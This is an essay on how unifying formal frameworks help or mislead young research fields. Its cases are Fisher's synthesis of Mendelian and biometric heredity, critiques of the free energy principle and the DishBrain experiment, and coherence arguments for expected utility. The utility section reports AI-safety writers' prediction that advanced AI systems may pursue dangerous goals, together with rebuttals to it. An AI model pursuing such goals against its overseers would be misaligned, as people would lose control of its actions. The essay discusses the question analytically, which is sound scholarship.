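# When unifying formal frameworks help or mislead a young research field

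## What a unifying framework is, and what makes a field young

A unifying formal framework is a set of mathematical concepts proposed as the common basis for findings that so far have separate explanations. Such proposals are common in young fields, where researchers have not yet agreed on concepts, methods or standards of success. Some frameworks sped up progress in their fields, while others led researchers to study structure that came from the mathematics rather than the world. One of the clearest successes is a 1918 paper on heredity that united two bodies of work whose leaders had fought each other for years.

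### Heredity before and after 1918

In 1900 three researchers drew attention to Gregor Mendel's forgotten experiments on peas. Mendel had explained sharply distinct traits, such as yellow and green seeds, by discrete factors (now called genes) that come in pairs, one from each parent. The Cambridge biologist William Bateson thought these factors were the general basis of heredity. A rival group, the biometricians, measured traits such as height, which vary continuously across large populations. They were led by the statistician Karl Pearson and the zoologist Raphael Weldon, who objected that even pea colour often varies gradually from yellow to green outside inbred lines. Davis (2022), in *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*, follows the quarrel from teasing letters between two friends to an angry public argument in 1904, by which time the editor of *Nature* was refusing to print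 more of their correspondence about it.

Part of the dispute was about how strongly the heights of parents and children should correlate if Mendel's rules held. Pearson calculated a correlation of 1/3, ignoring the environment and assuming complete dominance, meaning that one copy of the dominant factor has the same effect as two. The correlation in real families was 0.45 to 0.5, so Pearson rejected Mendelian factors as the basis of such traits, as Hill (2018) recounts in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*. In 1906 the statistician Udny Yule showed that the predicted correlation rises to 1/2 if people with one copy fall midway between the other two types. Pearson's test was therefore evidence against complete dominance but did not rule out Mendelian factors. Most readers ignored Yule's note, which was just over two pages long.

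The general derivation came from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, started from one factor with three types, which shift a measurement by *a*, *d* and −*a* and occur in the proportions *P*, 2*Q* and *R*. If *m* is the mean, the factor contributes this much variance (average squared deviation from the mean):

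α² = P(a − m)² + 2Q(d − m)² + R(a + m)²

The variances of independent factors add. As the number of factors *n* grows, the distribution of their total approaches the bell curve, and Fisher's measures of how far it still departs from that curve shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Many discrete factors together therefore produce a trait that varies smoothly.

Fisher then split the total variance σ² into two parts. The first, τ², is what remains if each extra copy of a factor adds the same amount. The second, ε², is the irregularity that dominance causes. With random mating and no environmental effects, the correlations are:

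- parent and child: ½τ² / σ²
- siblings: (½τ² + ¼ε²) / σ²

A parent passes on only one copy of each pair, so parent and child share none of the dominance part. Two siblings can receive the same pair, so they share a quarter of the dominance part. With complete dominance and both versions of each factor equally common, ε² is a third of σ², and the parental correlation is ½ × ⅔ = 1/3, Pearson's figure. Without dominance it is 1/2, Yule's figure. Comparing the parental and sibling correlations can also distinguish dominance from random environmental effects, which Yule had thought correlations could not do. Environmental effects lower both correlations in the same proportion, whereas dominance lowers the sibling correlation only half as much as the parental one.

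Fisher tested his formulas on family measurements that Pearson and a colleague had published. He extended the formulas to allow for the resemblance between husbands and wives, assumed no environmental influence, and calculated the correlation between siblings from the correlations between spouses and between parents and children. For height he got 0.536, against a measured 0.543. The values for forearm length agreed about as well. For arm span, the calculated value was off by 0.039, about twice the standard error.

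Neither camp welcomed the result at first. When Fisher sent the paper to the Royal Society in London in 1916, the referees were Pearson and Reginald Punnett, a close collaborator of Bateson. Punnett (1916), in his *Referee's report*, did not recommend publication. Fisher withdrew the paper, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh printed it two years later. When a field is divided, its experts' first judgment of a framework is weak evidence for or against it.

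### Framework, theory, model, principle and notation

People use these words loosely, which causes much confusion about what a piece of mathematics has achieved. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) defines the first three roughly as the table does. The other two matter just as much when the framework is mathematical.

| Term | Meaning | Example from heredity | What could count against it |
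|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A language and a set of concepts for building theories | Describe any measurable trait by the variance that each kind of cause contributes | A long run of poor theories, or a better language |
| Theory | A set of ideas that explains certain phenomena | Many Mendelian factors, and almost nothing else, make people differ in height | Observation |
| Model | A definite structure that stands for a phenomenon | The two correlation formulas, applied to a randomly mating population | Observation of that population |
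| Principle | A mathematical statement that holds by derivation | The variances of independent causes add | Only a mistake in the proof |
| Notation | A way of writing things down | The letters *a*, *d* and −*a* | Inconvenience |

A change of notation does not change a field's claims. According to *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* (2021), Douglas Falconer's 1960 textbook made Fisher's methods popular by using simpler symbols and derivations. No fact about heredity depended on the switch. This suggests a rough test for any new framework. If its results can be translated back into the old vocabulary without losing any predictions or connections between findings, the framework is only a new notation.

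A theory can fail while its framework survives. Fisher concluded that non-heritable causes very probably account for less than 5 percent of the variance in height, and he attributed 21 percent to dominance. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* (2012) instead gives the heritability of height as about 80 percent, and Hill adds that effects such as dominance contribute little. Geneticists made these corrections within Fisher's framework, by assigning new values to his variance components. This resilience is useful, but it also makes frameworks hard to judge, because researchers can always blame a failed prediction on the theory alone.

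Unification means covering the same phenomena with fewer independent assumptions. Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that this is central to scientific explanation, because we understand the world better when there are fewer facts we must simply accept. Before Fisher, the correlation for each kind of relative was a separate measurement, and none of them was connected to Mendel's ratios for distinct traits. Fisher derived the correlations for parents, siblings, uncles and cousins from Mendel's factors plus a few quantities for dominance, environment and the choice of mates. Consistency is weaker than unification, because by itself it removes no assumption from either theory. Yule had already argued in 1902 that Mendel's theory and the statistical study of relatives were consistent and might one day form a single theory.

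### Fields before their first paradigm

The usual vocabulary for young fields comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he describes a paradigm as an achievement that draws a lasting group of followers away from competing approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. It gives a mature field its shared concepts, exemplary solutions and standards. Kuhn's readers call a field without a paradigm preparadigmatic. Its members divide into schools, and each author rebuilds the subject from its foundations. Nobody can tell which facts matter, so people collect the ones that are easiest to find. Early catalogues of electrical effects, for example, almost never mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the rebound seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

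Kuhn's best example of how a field moves past competing schools is eighteenth-century electricity. One school took attraction as the basic phenomenon, another gave repulsion equal rank, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Some members of the third school tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most electricians, although his theory never fully explained the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn concludes that paradigms win because they do better than their rivals on a few problems that the whole group regards as acute. Fisher's paper fits this description well, because it used the Mendelians' factors to solve a problem the biometricians already had, the correlations between relatives. A framework that succeeds only on questions its adherents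 invented does not meet this standard.

Kuhn's stages are hard to measure, however. He supported them with case histories but gave no procedure by which two observers could agree that a field had just matured. He conceded that the passage to maturity has seldom been as sudden or as clear-cut as his schematic account implies. Levenstein and colleagues cite historical and sociological work finding that scientists do not in practice proceed by falsification and paradigm shifts. Even in heredity, which Kuhn names as a field with a late first paradigm, researchers are hard to sort into schools. *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry*, by Shan, shows that Yule, Weldon and Weldon's student Darbishire, all supposedly biometricians, held views that fit neither the Mendelian nor the biometrician label. It seems safer to judge whether a field is young by evidence that anyone can look up: whether its researchers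 define their central terms alike, accept one another's methods, and agree on what a solved problem would look like.

### Help and harm

A framework helps when it lets researchers answer the field's existing questions faster, predict measurements that they did not use to build the theory, or put results from groups with different material on one scale. Fisher's sibling correlations are an example of prediction, though others had already measured the values. Comparability may have been the larger gain, because researchers can estimate his components from the resemblance between relatives without knowing how many genes are involved, and can use the same method for any measurable trait.

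Direct evidence for the many small factors came much later. According to *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021), the many-factor model remained mainly a theoretical abstraction for a long time. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* (2023) describes a score built from 3,198 genetic variants that explains 31.6 percent of the variance in height among 158,951 people. Gains in speed are the hardest to establish, because there is no history of genetics without Fisher to compare against. Davis is right to hedge, writing only that the quarrel "arguably stalled" progress.

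The most distinctive harm is false structure, meaning entities, distinctions or questions that come from a framework's form and correspond to nothing in the phenomena. Fisher warned of one case in his opening paragraph, where he cautioned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation". His analysis ascribes 54 percent of the variance in height to ancestry, and a careless reader may conclude that 54 percent of one person's height comes from that person's ancestors. But the figure describes differences across a population, and an individual's height can't be divided this way. Fisher's overestimate of dominance was an ordinary error by comparison, because dominance is real and others were able to use the framework to measure it and find less.

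Idealisations carry the same risk. Geneticists often let the number of factors go to infinity because this makes the mathematics tractable, as *Singular effect of linkage on long-term genetic gain in Fisher's infinitesimal model* (2024) explains. This is harmless as long as researchers remember that genomes are finite. In *Development of theoretical frameworks in neuroscience* (2022), Rotstein and Santamaria say they think neuroscientists have sometimes forgotten that their models are idealisations. Their example is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which reduces a neuron to a voltage that builds up with input, leaks away and resets after a spike. They complain that such models have become the foundation of theory, and that researchers then design experiments to suit them.

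Frameworks can also hide anomalies. Kuhn observes that phenomena that do not fit the framework "are often not seen at all". One way to check for this is to see whether rivals or outsiders have recorded what adherents pass over. Fisher again set a good example. Published correlations between first cousins averaged 0.336, or 0.270 after a correction, while his formulas gave between 0.18 and 0.24 for height. He blamed the data, as defenders of a framework tend to do, but he also reported the discrepancy in his summary, argued that inheritance cannot make cousins as alike as uncles and nephews, and said what records would settle the matter.

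The remaining harm is that a framework can draw effort away from better work. Kuhn, in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, grants that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that its tools cannot express. But he also says the same narrowness gives mature science its depth, so showing that a framework is narrow isn't enough to show that it does this harm. A critic also has to name the better work that the same people could have done instead.

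Believing a framework's claims and spending effort to develop it are separate decisions. Developing a framework can make sense even when it is unlikely to succeed, if the work is easy or the possible gain is large. Levenstein and colleagues note that scientists take many attitudes to a theory besides acceptance and rejection. Pearson did the first full calculation of what Mendelian factors imply for height. He rejected the hypothesis, but his work gave Yule and Fisher the result they needed to correct. The electricians who thought of electricity as a fluid had a theory that could barely explain attraction and repulsion, but their attempts to bottle the fluid produced the Leyden jar.

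Two young fields now face such decisions about several frameworks at once. Interpretability is research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its insides. Agent foundations is mathematical research on what agents, goals and rational choice are, meant to apply to advanced AI. Researchers dispute whether interpretability already has a paradigm, and whether work on aligning AI with human intentions should look for one at all. In either field, someone weighing a framework can go through these checks in order:

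1. Separate the mathematics from the empirical claims.
2. Ask whether the framework could fit any outcome.
3. Measure how much it unifies.
4. Find out which facts researchers had established before the framework arrived.
5. See whether anyone can measure its quantities.
6. Test whether its assumptions hold in the systems at issue.
7. Agree in advance what would count against it.
8. Decide how much effort to commit and when to stop.

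## Separate the mathematics from the empirical claims: the free energy principle

The first check is to separate a framework's derived results from its assumptions, then identify the assumption behind each successful prediction. If rival theories share that assumption, the success gives no reason to prefer the framework. If someone added the assumption for a single application, most of the credit belongs to the addition. The free energy principle is a good example because its supporters and critics accept much of the same mathematics but disagree about whether the principle tells us anything about the brain.

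The neuroscientist Karl Friston began developing the free energy principle in the mid-2000s, at first as an account of the brain. In its broadest form, it covers anything that keeps itself apart from its surroundings. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) lay out the argument as a chain of conditions in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*. The first is that a system stays in a steady pattern of states despite random disturbances, as an organism does while it lives. The second is that a boundary, called a Markov blanket, separates internal from external states, so that once the boundary's state is known, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones. Under some further technical assumptions, the internal states then change as if the system were inferring what lies beyond the boundary.

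That conclusion is a principle, so no observation can refute it by itself. Whether a brain meets the conditions is a separate, empirical question. Millidge and colleagues take the steady state as an axiom, but real organisms grow and age, so they can meet the conditions only approximately. A process theory combines a principle with specific assumptions about a real system, and observation can refute the combination. The principle's two main process theories are predictive coding and active inference.

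### What variational free energy measures

Suppose an observer receives an observation *o* and wants to know which hidden state *s* produced it. The observer has a generative model, which consists of a prior probability p(s) for each state and a likelihood p(o|s) of the observation in that state. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief, the posterior:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

The denominator p(o) is a sum over every possible state, and with many states nobody can compute it. Physicists, and later machine learning researchers, got round this by turning the problem into a search. They pick a candidate belief q(s) and give it a score, the variational free energy:

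F[q] = Σ q(s) log [ q(s) / p(o,s) ]

Since p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), the score splits into two parts:

F[q] = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ] − log p(o)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q matches the posterior and positive otherwise. Log p(o) is the log evidence, and its negative, the surprisal, measures how improbable the observation was under the model. The surprisal doesn't depend on q, so for a given observation the only way to lower the free energy is to bring q closer to the posterior.

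For example, suppose a room is equally likely to be occupied or empty. A sensor clicks with probability 0.8 if someone is there and 0.2 if not. The sensor clicks. The probability of a click was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.693 nats.

| Belief that the room is occupied | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 |
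| 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.730 |

The minimum is at 0.8, the same value Bayes' rule gives (0.4 / 0.5). Nothing in the calculation concerns brains or energy. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, traces the method to the physicist Richard Feynman, who used it to approximate a physical quantity, Helmholtz free energy. Machine learning researchers adopted the mathematics in the 1990s and dropped the physical meaning.

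### What each added assumption predicts

In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) examines the principle's assumptions one at a time to work out which deserve credit or blame for its predictions. A prediction might fail because the brain isn't Bayesian, or because the assumed generative model or algorithm is wrong.

When the candidate beliefs are unrestricted, minimising free energy is the same as exact Bayesian inference, as in the example. Any experiment in which people correctly weigh prior knowledge against new evidence therefore supports the older Bayesian brain hypothesis as much as it supports the free energy principle.

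Differences from exact Bayesian inference appear when the search covers only some beliefs, which is necessary in practice. The most common restriction, the mean-field approximation, treats the parts of the hidden state as independent. Suppose exactly one of two people, Ann and Ben, is in the room, and each is equally likely. A belief that gives each of them an independent probability of 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.25 to both being there and 0.25 to neither. These cases are impossible, so the free energy is infinite. The restricted search therefore produces a belief that one particular person is certainly there, while exact inference gives each a probability of 0.5. Gershman notes that when the restriction applies across a sequence of events, beliefs depend on the order of the evidence, and that such errors appear in human behaviour. But the approximation often works well, and then its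 predictions are hard to distinguish from those of exact inference.

Predictive coding is the hypothesis that feedback pathways in the brain carry predictions and feedforward pathways carry the errors in them. Many people take it to be what the principle implies. Gershman shows that the derivation needs four assumptions:

1. The generative model is a hierarchy, in which higher-level states generate lower-level ones.
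2. The candidate beliefs are independent across parts and have the shape of a bell curve.
3. A quadratic curve around the most probable state replaces the true free energy (the Laplace approximation).
4. The brain finds the minimum by gradient descent, that is, by repeated small steps downhill.

Under the third assumption, a system that uses the approximation no longer minimises free energy, and Gershman points out that it isn't guaranteed to reach a sensible answer. Friston accepts that extra steps are necessary, and in *The Physics of 'As If'* he derives predictive coding only after applying three approximations, including the mean-field and Laplace approximations. Predictive coding is also older than the free energy principle. Millidge and colleagues date its first application to the brain to 1982 and its formal link with free energy to 2003. Error signals in the cortex are therefore evidence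 for predictive coding rather than for the principle, which only shows how predictive coding might follow from approximate inference.

Active inference extends the scheme to action. The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy, which, if its beliefs are exact, equals the entropy (unpredictability) of the coming observations minus the information they are expected to provide:

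G(π) = H[o|π] − I(π)

The observer in the earlier example can now choose whether to switch the sensor on. With the sensor on, the entropy is 0.693 and the expected information is 0.193, so G is 0.500. With it off, the reading is always blank and G is 0. An agent that only seeks information would switch the sensor on, while an agent that minimises this G leaves it off. Gershman describes this general pattern as a form of risk aversion, which a pure information-seeker lacks. He also notes that the two agents agree when the action fully determines the observation. This agreement is nearly trivial, because an observation that is certain in advance conveys no information, so the expected information and G are both zero.

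An agent that prefers a blank sensor is a poor model of an animal, so free energy theorists usually treat the log probability of an outcome as its utility. On this reading, an animal "expects" to be warm and fed because ancestors that spent long periods cold or hungry left fewer descendants, and it acts to make the expectation come true. Gershman concludes that this is ordinary Bayesian decision theory in a different notation, as long as utilities and probabilities coincide. The preference for informative actions is not distinctive either, since an ordinary utility-maximiser with several decisions ahead will also give up some immediate reward for useful information. New predictions arise only where an animal's expectations differ from its wants.

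| Assumptions in force | Prediction beyond exact Bayesian theory | What to blame if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy with any belief allowed | None | The Bayesian hypothesis or the generative model |
| A restricted family of beliefs | Specific errors, such as effects of order | The choice of family |
| Predictive coding | Separate pathways for errors and predictions | Any of the four assumptions |
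| Active inference | Avoidance of unpredictable outcomes, even at a cost in information | Expected free energy as the rule for choosing actions |
| Utility as log probability | None, unless wants and expectations differ | The equation of wanting with expecting |

### Is the principle empty?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and adds that the same is true of every proven theorem. Anything that follows from the principle also follows from its premises, so for him the only question is whether it helps. His test is whether people keep ending up using a theorem even when they try to avoid it. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry of physical laws to a conserved quantity, passes because a direct proof that a floating molecule keeps its angular momentum is nearly a proof of the theorem. He finds nothing similar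 for the free energy principle. A thermostat can be described as "predicting" a constant temperature, but thinking of it as a feedback controller is more useful for working out what happens if its spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both trip before the heater starts. Byrnes considers the separate claim that the cortex does approximate Bayesian inference substantive and possibly true.

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025) is harsher and calls for scientists to retire the framework. It argues that the principle's supporters treat every outcome as confirmation and have never produced a novel, testable prediction that wasn't fitted to known results. The next check addresses the first of these problems.

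Andrews agrees that the principle is empty but sees no harm in that. The Lotka-Volterra equations, for example, can describe oscillating chemical reactions, as Alfred Lotka used them in 1910, or predator and prey numbers in the Adriatic, as Vito Volterra used them in 1926. They describe fish only when their variables are interpreted as fish populations. Andrews proposes keeping the name "free energy principle" for the mathematics and judging each model built on it separately. On this view, asking whether the mathematics is falsifiable is a category mistake.

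Andrews pairs this defence with a warning about false structure. Some of the principle's supporters have written that a system is alive if and only if its active inference entails a generative model. Andrews replies that anyone who describes a system with this formalism has already made the assumptions that produce a generative model, so we learn nothing about living things from finding one.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, deny that they confuse the model with the world. They distinguish the scientist's model of a system from the system's model of its environment, and argue that the mathematics keeps the two apart. The distinction is sound, but their second kind of model requires very little. They allow that anything coupled to another thing models it in a "very trivial sense", because its states carry an estimate of the other's states.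 In that sense the brain performs inference, but so do most physical objects, so the claim cannot help explain what brains do differently. Friston himself explains "as if" as a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that surprisal can equal the minimised free energy in a system that is not performing Bayesian inference.

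Byrnes, Andrews and Gershman agree more than their tone suggests. All three hold that the free energy principle alone makes no empirical claim, but that models built with it can. The remaining dispute is whether the principle is a good starting point for such models.

### The comparison with least action

Supporters often answer the charge that the free energy principle is empty by pointing to the principle of least action, which physicists value although no experiment could refute it by itself. Physicists use a formula called the Lagrangian to calculate a number, the action, for each possible path of an object. The object follows a path for which small changes leave the action the same. For a ball of mass *m*, speed *v* and height *h*, the Lagrangian is ½mv² − mgh, so the ball should accelerate downward at *g* whatever its mass. The comparison holds as far as logical status goes, because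 if balls fell differently, physicists would change the Lagrangian and keep the principle.

The comparison with the principle of least action breaks down over what must be specified before each principle can be applied. Least action needs a Lagrangian, and one short Lagrangian covers every falling ball, while a few more cover most of mechanics. The free energy principle needs a generative model, and Gershman observes that researchers change the model, the approximation and the proposed neural implementation from one application to the next. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) quotes a passage in which Ramstead and co-authors concede that the empirical success of such principles is separate from their mathematical consistency. They call it a "striking empirical fact" that physical systems conform to the theories derived from these principles. Least action owes its reputation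 to that empirical success, and the free energy principle needs empirical support of its own.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston also restate least action in terms of surprisal, with the classical path as the least surprising one. They add that physicists can rewrite their laws this way without the free energy principle. The restatement therefore adds no support for the principle.

### Neurons in a dish

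Most experiments in this area test process theories, and their results bear on the principle only if the process theory follows from it. *A reply to Byrnes* defends the principle but doubts that it does. A recent version of the principle concerns beliefs about the present, whereas active inference needs beliefs about the future, and the paper finds the published argument connecting the two unconvincing. It treats active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it.

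Much of the evidence comes from neurons grown on electrode arrays. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, stimulated cultured cortical cells with signals of known statistical structure and tested whether the responses were consistent with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. According to a 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, some neurons came to respond selectively to one of the hidden sources behind the mixed signals. The review describes a later study with two hidden sources, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* by Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), as the most direct evidence yet that such networks perform variational inference. But it also attributes the earliest results to Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections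 between neurons that fire together. Data that fit both descriptions cannot favour free energy over Hebbian plasticity.

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which the reply to Byrnes gives as an example of a claim that is hard to make sense of without the framework. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of mouse or human cortical cells to a simulated game of Pong. Eight electrodes delivered pulses whose location and rate indicated the ball's position. Activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered a regular burst at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The team, which included Friston, used active inference to predict that cultures would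 learn to hit the ball to avoid unpredictable input.

The first experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes: 101 with mouse cells, 138 with human cells and 160 controls. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and paddles driven by random noise. Only the two groups of cultures that played the game had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and in those last 15 minutes both outperformed every control. The human cells had started out worse than the chips without cells. The cultures seemed to relearn the task in each session, and the team found no robust learning from day to day.

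A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group received the original feedback. In the Silent group, a miss led to a pause without stimulation before the random restart. In the No-feedback group, the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the original feedback produced significant improvement over time, though late in the session the Silent cultures did better than the No-feedback cultures.

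This is good evidence that feedback changes what the cultures do. It is weaker evidence for active inference, partly because of the results for the team's own measure of surprise, the entropy of the culture's activity. Entropy rose after random feedback, as predicted, but it rose even higher after the silent pauses, which produced no significant learning. Kagan and colleagues respond that entropy inside the culture need not mirror the entropy of its input, and that minimising entropy alone may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour. They call the findings supportive but not conclusive, and say future work should include a generative model. Without one, nobody can calculate how surprising a given input was to the culture.

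The other reason is that simpler explanations exist. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, simulated networks that reproduced earlier learning results from living neurons without reference to free energy. Their networks adjust each connection according to which neuron fires first. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* (2020) reports that such networks learn behaviours that stop external stimulation and avoid behaviours that start it. In DishBrain, a miss brought four seconds of stimulation and a hit a tenth of a second, so a network that merely avoids stimulation would also have learned to hit. This account does not easily explain the Silent group, in which a miss switched the stimulation off and should have become attractive. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that regular bursts might stabilise connections while irregular ones disrupt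 them, a mechanism that can also be described without the free energy principle.

Other neuroscientists were less impressed by the learning than the press was. One, quoted by the Science Media Centre on the day of publication, called the results "not a surprise", given how neuronal networks adapt to input. Cultured networks had already controlled robots and simulated animals, though either without a defined goal or without learning, according to *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008). The word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title drew the most criticism, and *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Still, DishBrain counts against the charge that free energy theorists never make testable predictions. The framework was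 useful in suggesting the experiment, but the result depends on the principle much less than the study's framing implies.

### Five commitments that make a claim testable

The same looseness affects predictive processing, the wider family of theories that includes predictive coding and active inference. *Predict this* (Samara, 2026) cites recent reviews that find mixed support for these theories, partly because vague constructs make the claims hard to refute. "Precision", the weight the brain gives to a signal or prior belief, is especially flexible, since researchers can invoke it after the fact to explain an effect in either direction.

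Samara's example is anxiety. One explanation is that anxious people hold overly precise prior beliefs about threatening bodily states, which resist correction. Another is that their brains give too little weight to signals from the body. If anxious people do worse at sensing their own heartbeat, either explanation can account for it. But the first implies that changing people's expectations of threat should have a larger effect than changing the quality of the bodily signal, and the second implies the reverse.

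She asks authors who have no full computational model to state their position on five points in advance. Applying these points to DishBrain shows where the weakness is.

| Commitment | DishBrain |
|---|---|
| What the system predicts, and over what time | Its next input, within a session, but with no explicit generative model |
| How to measure prediction error, and which way it should move | Entropy of the culture's activity, which should rise after random feedback |
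| Which uncertainty matters, and how the study changes it | Predictability of feedback, though length and frequency change with it |
| How the system reduces error | By moving the paddle |
| A prediction on which a rival account disagrees | The Silent condition, which separates the accounts only in part |

Samara gives the last commitment the most weight. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) treats active inference as falsifiable, but reports that some researchers doubt it differs enough from its rivals to meet this commitment. In one attempt to meet it, supporters of active inference and of two rival theories of consciousness are jointly testing their contrasting predictions in the University of Amsterdam's INTREPID project. Corcoran and colleagues (2025) have compared what the three theories set out to explain.

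A sharper DishBrain test could reverse the lengths of the feedback, so that a hit brings four seconds of regular pulses and a miss brings a tenth of a second of random ones. This would need little new equipment. The cultures should still learn to hit the ball if they avoid unpredictability, but should learn to miss it if they avoid stimulation.

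## Check whether the framework could fit any outcome

The second check is to try to fit the framework to a system it ought to exclude. If it fits, its agreement with the systems people care about is a trivial fit, meaning it would have agreed with any data. Critics make this charge against the free energy principle. But the check is easier to learn on expected utility theory, which describes agents, and causal abstraction, which describes neural networks, because researchers have shown exactly how an unwanted fit arises in each. In their most general forms, both frameworks fit almost anything, and their content comes from restrictions that people often leave unstated.

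### Money pumps and the expected utility theorem

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Expected utility theory describes an agent as choosing whatever has the highest average utility, weighted by probability. People often expect capable agents to fit this description because agents that don't can lose money for nothing. Suppose a trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. Three swaps can leave it with the fruit it started with and three cents less.

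| Trade | Fruit held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for cherry | Cherry | $0.99 |
| Cherry for banana | Banana | $0.98 |
| Banana for apple | Apple | $0.97 |

After 33 rounds the trader has an apple and one cent. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over the three fruits can represent the trader's preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple.

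The framework's central theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with stated probabilities. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is Z in both cases.
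- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents its preferences, so that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, an agent with utilities of 1 for an apple, 0.6 for a banana and 0 for a cherry prefers a banana to an even chance of an apple or a cherry, which has an expected utility of 0.5. It would give up the banana for a 70 percent chance of an apple and a 30 percent chance of a cherry. The theorem is a principle, but whether a particular agent satisfies its axioms is an empirical question. The answer depends on what counts as an outcome.

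### A utility function for any behaviour

Writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. His construction, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also sets out, uses a utility function over whole histories instead of single goods. Take whatever the agent actually did, call that history h*, and define:

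U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise

Expected utility theory ought to exclude the fruit trader, but this function fits the trader perfectly. It assigns a utility of 1 to the history in which the trader makes all three swaps and ends up three cents poorer, and 0 to every other history, so refusing a swap would have been a mistake. The trader's preferences among fruits still form a cycle, but its preferences among histories don't, because a banana bought with a cherry and a banana given up for an apple belong to different histories. The fit also doesn't help predict the trader's next move, because for every possible next move there is a function that makes it optimal.

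*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Coherence alone gives no reason to ignore utility functions such as one that only rewards losing three cents on fruit. There is a good reason to ignore them, which is that nobody would build a machine with that aim, but this is a fact about the people who build machines.

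The simplest way to make the utility framework testable again is to fix the outcomes in advance and let utility depend only on which one the agent gets. Three fruits make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, of which six match a ranking and two are cycles. With ten items there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, and only about one in ten million matches a ranking, so an agent that chose arbitrarily would be unlikely to pass this test.

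Another restriction is that the utility function must be much simpler than a list of the behaviour it explains. Asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances also helps, but only if utility can't depend on the whole history. Otherwise the function can be defined separately for each circumstance to fit whatever the agent would have done.

### Must an agent with incomplete preferences lose?

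Once the outcomes are fixed, the money pump is a reason to avoid cycles. But the theorem needs all four axioms, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *there are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows agents must satisfy them to avoid needless losses. He examines the results that writers on AI safety cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments describe bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

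Thornley argues that completeness doesn't follow from the fact that an agent offered two things has to do something, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness rules out this second kind of case, which Thornley calls a preferential gap.

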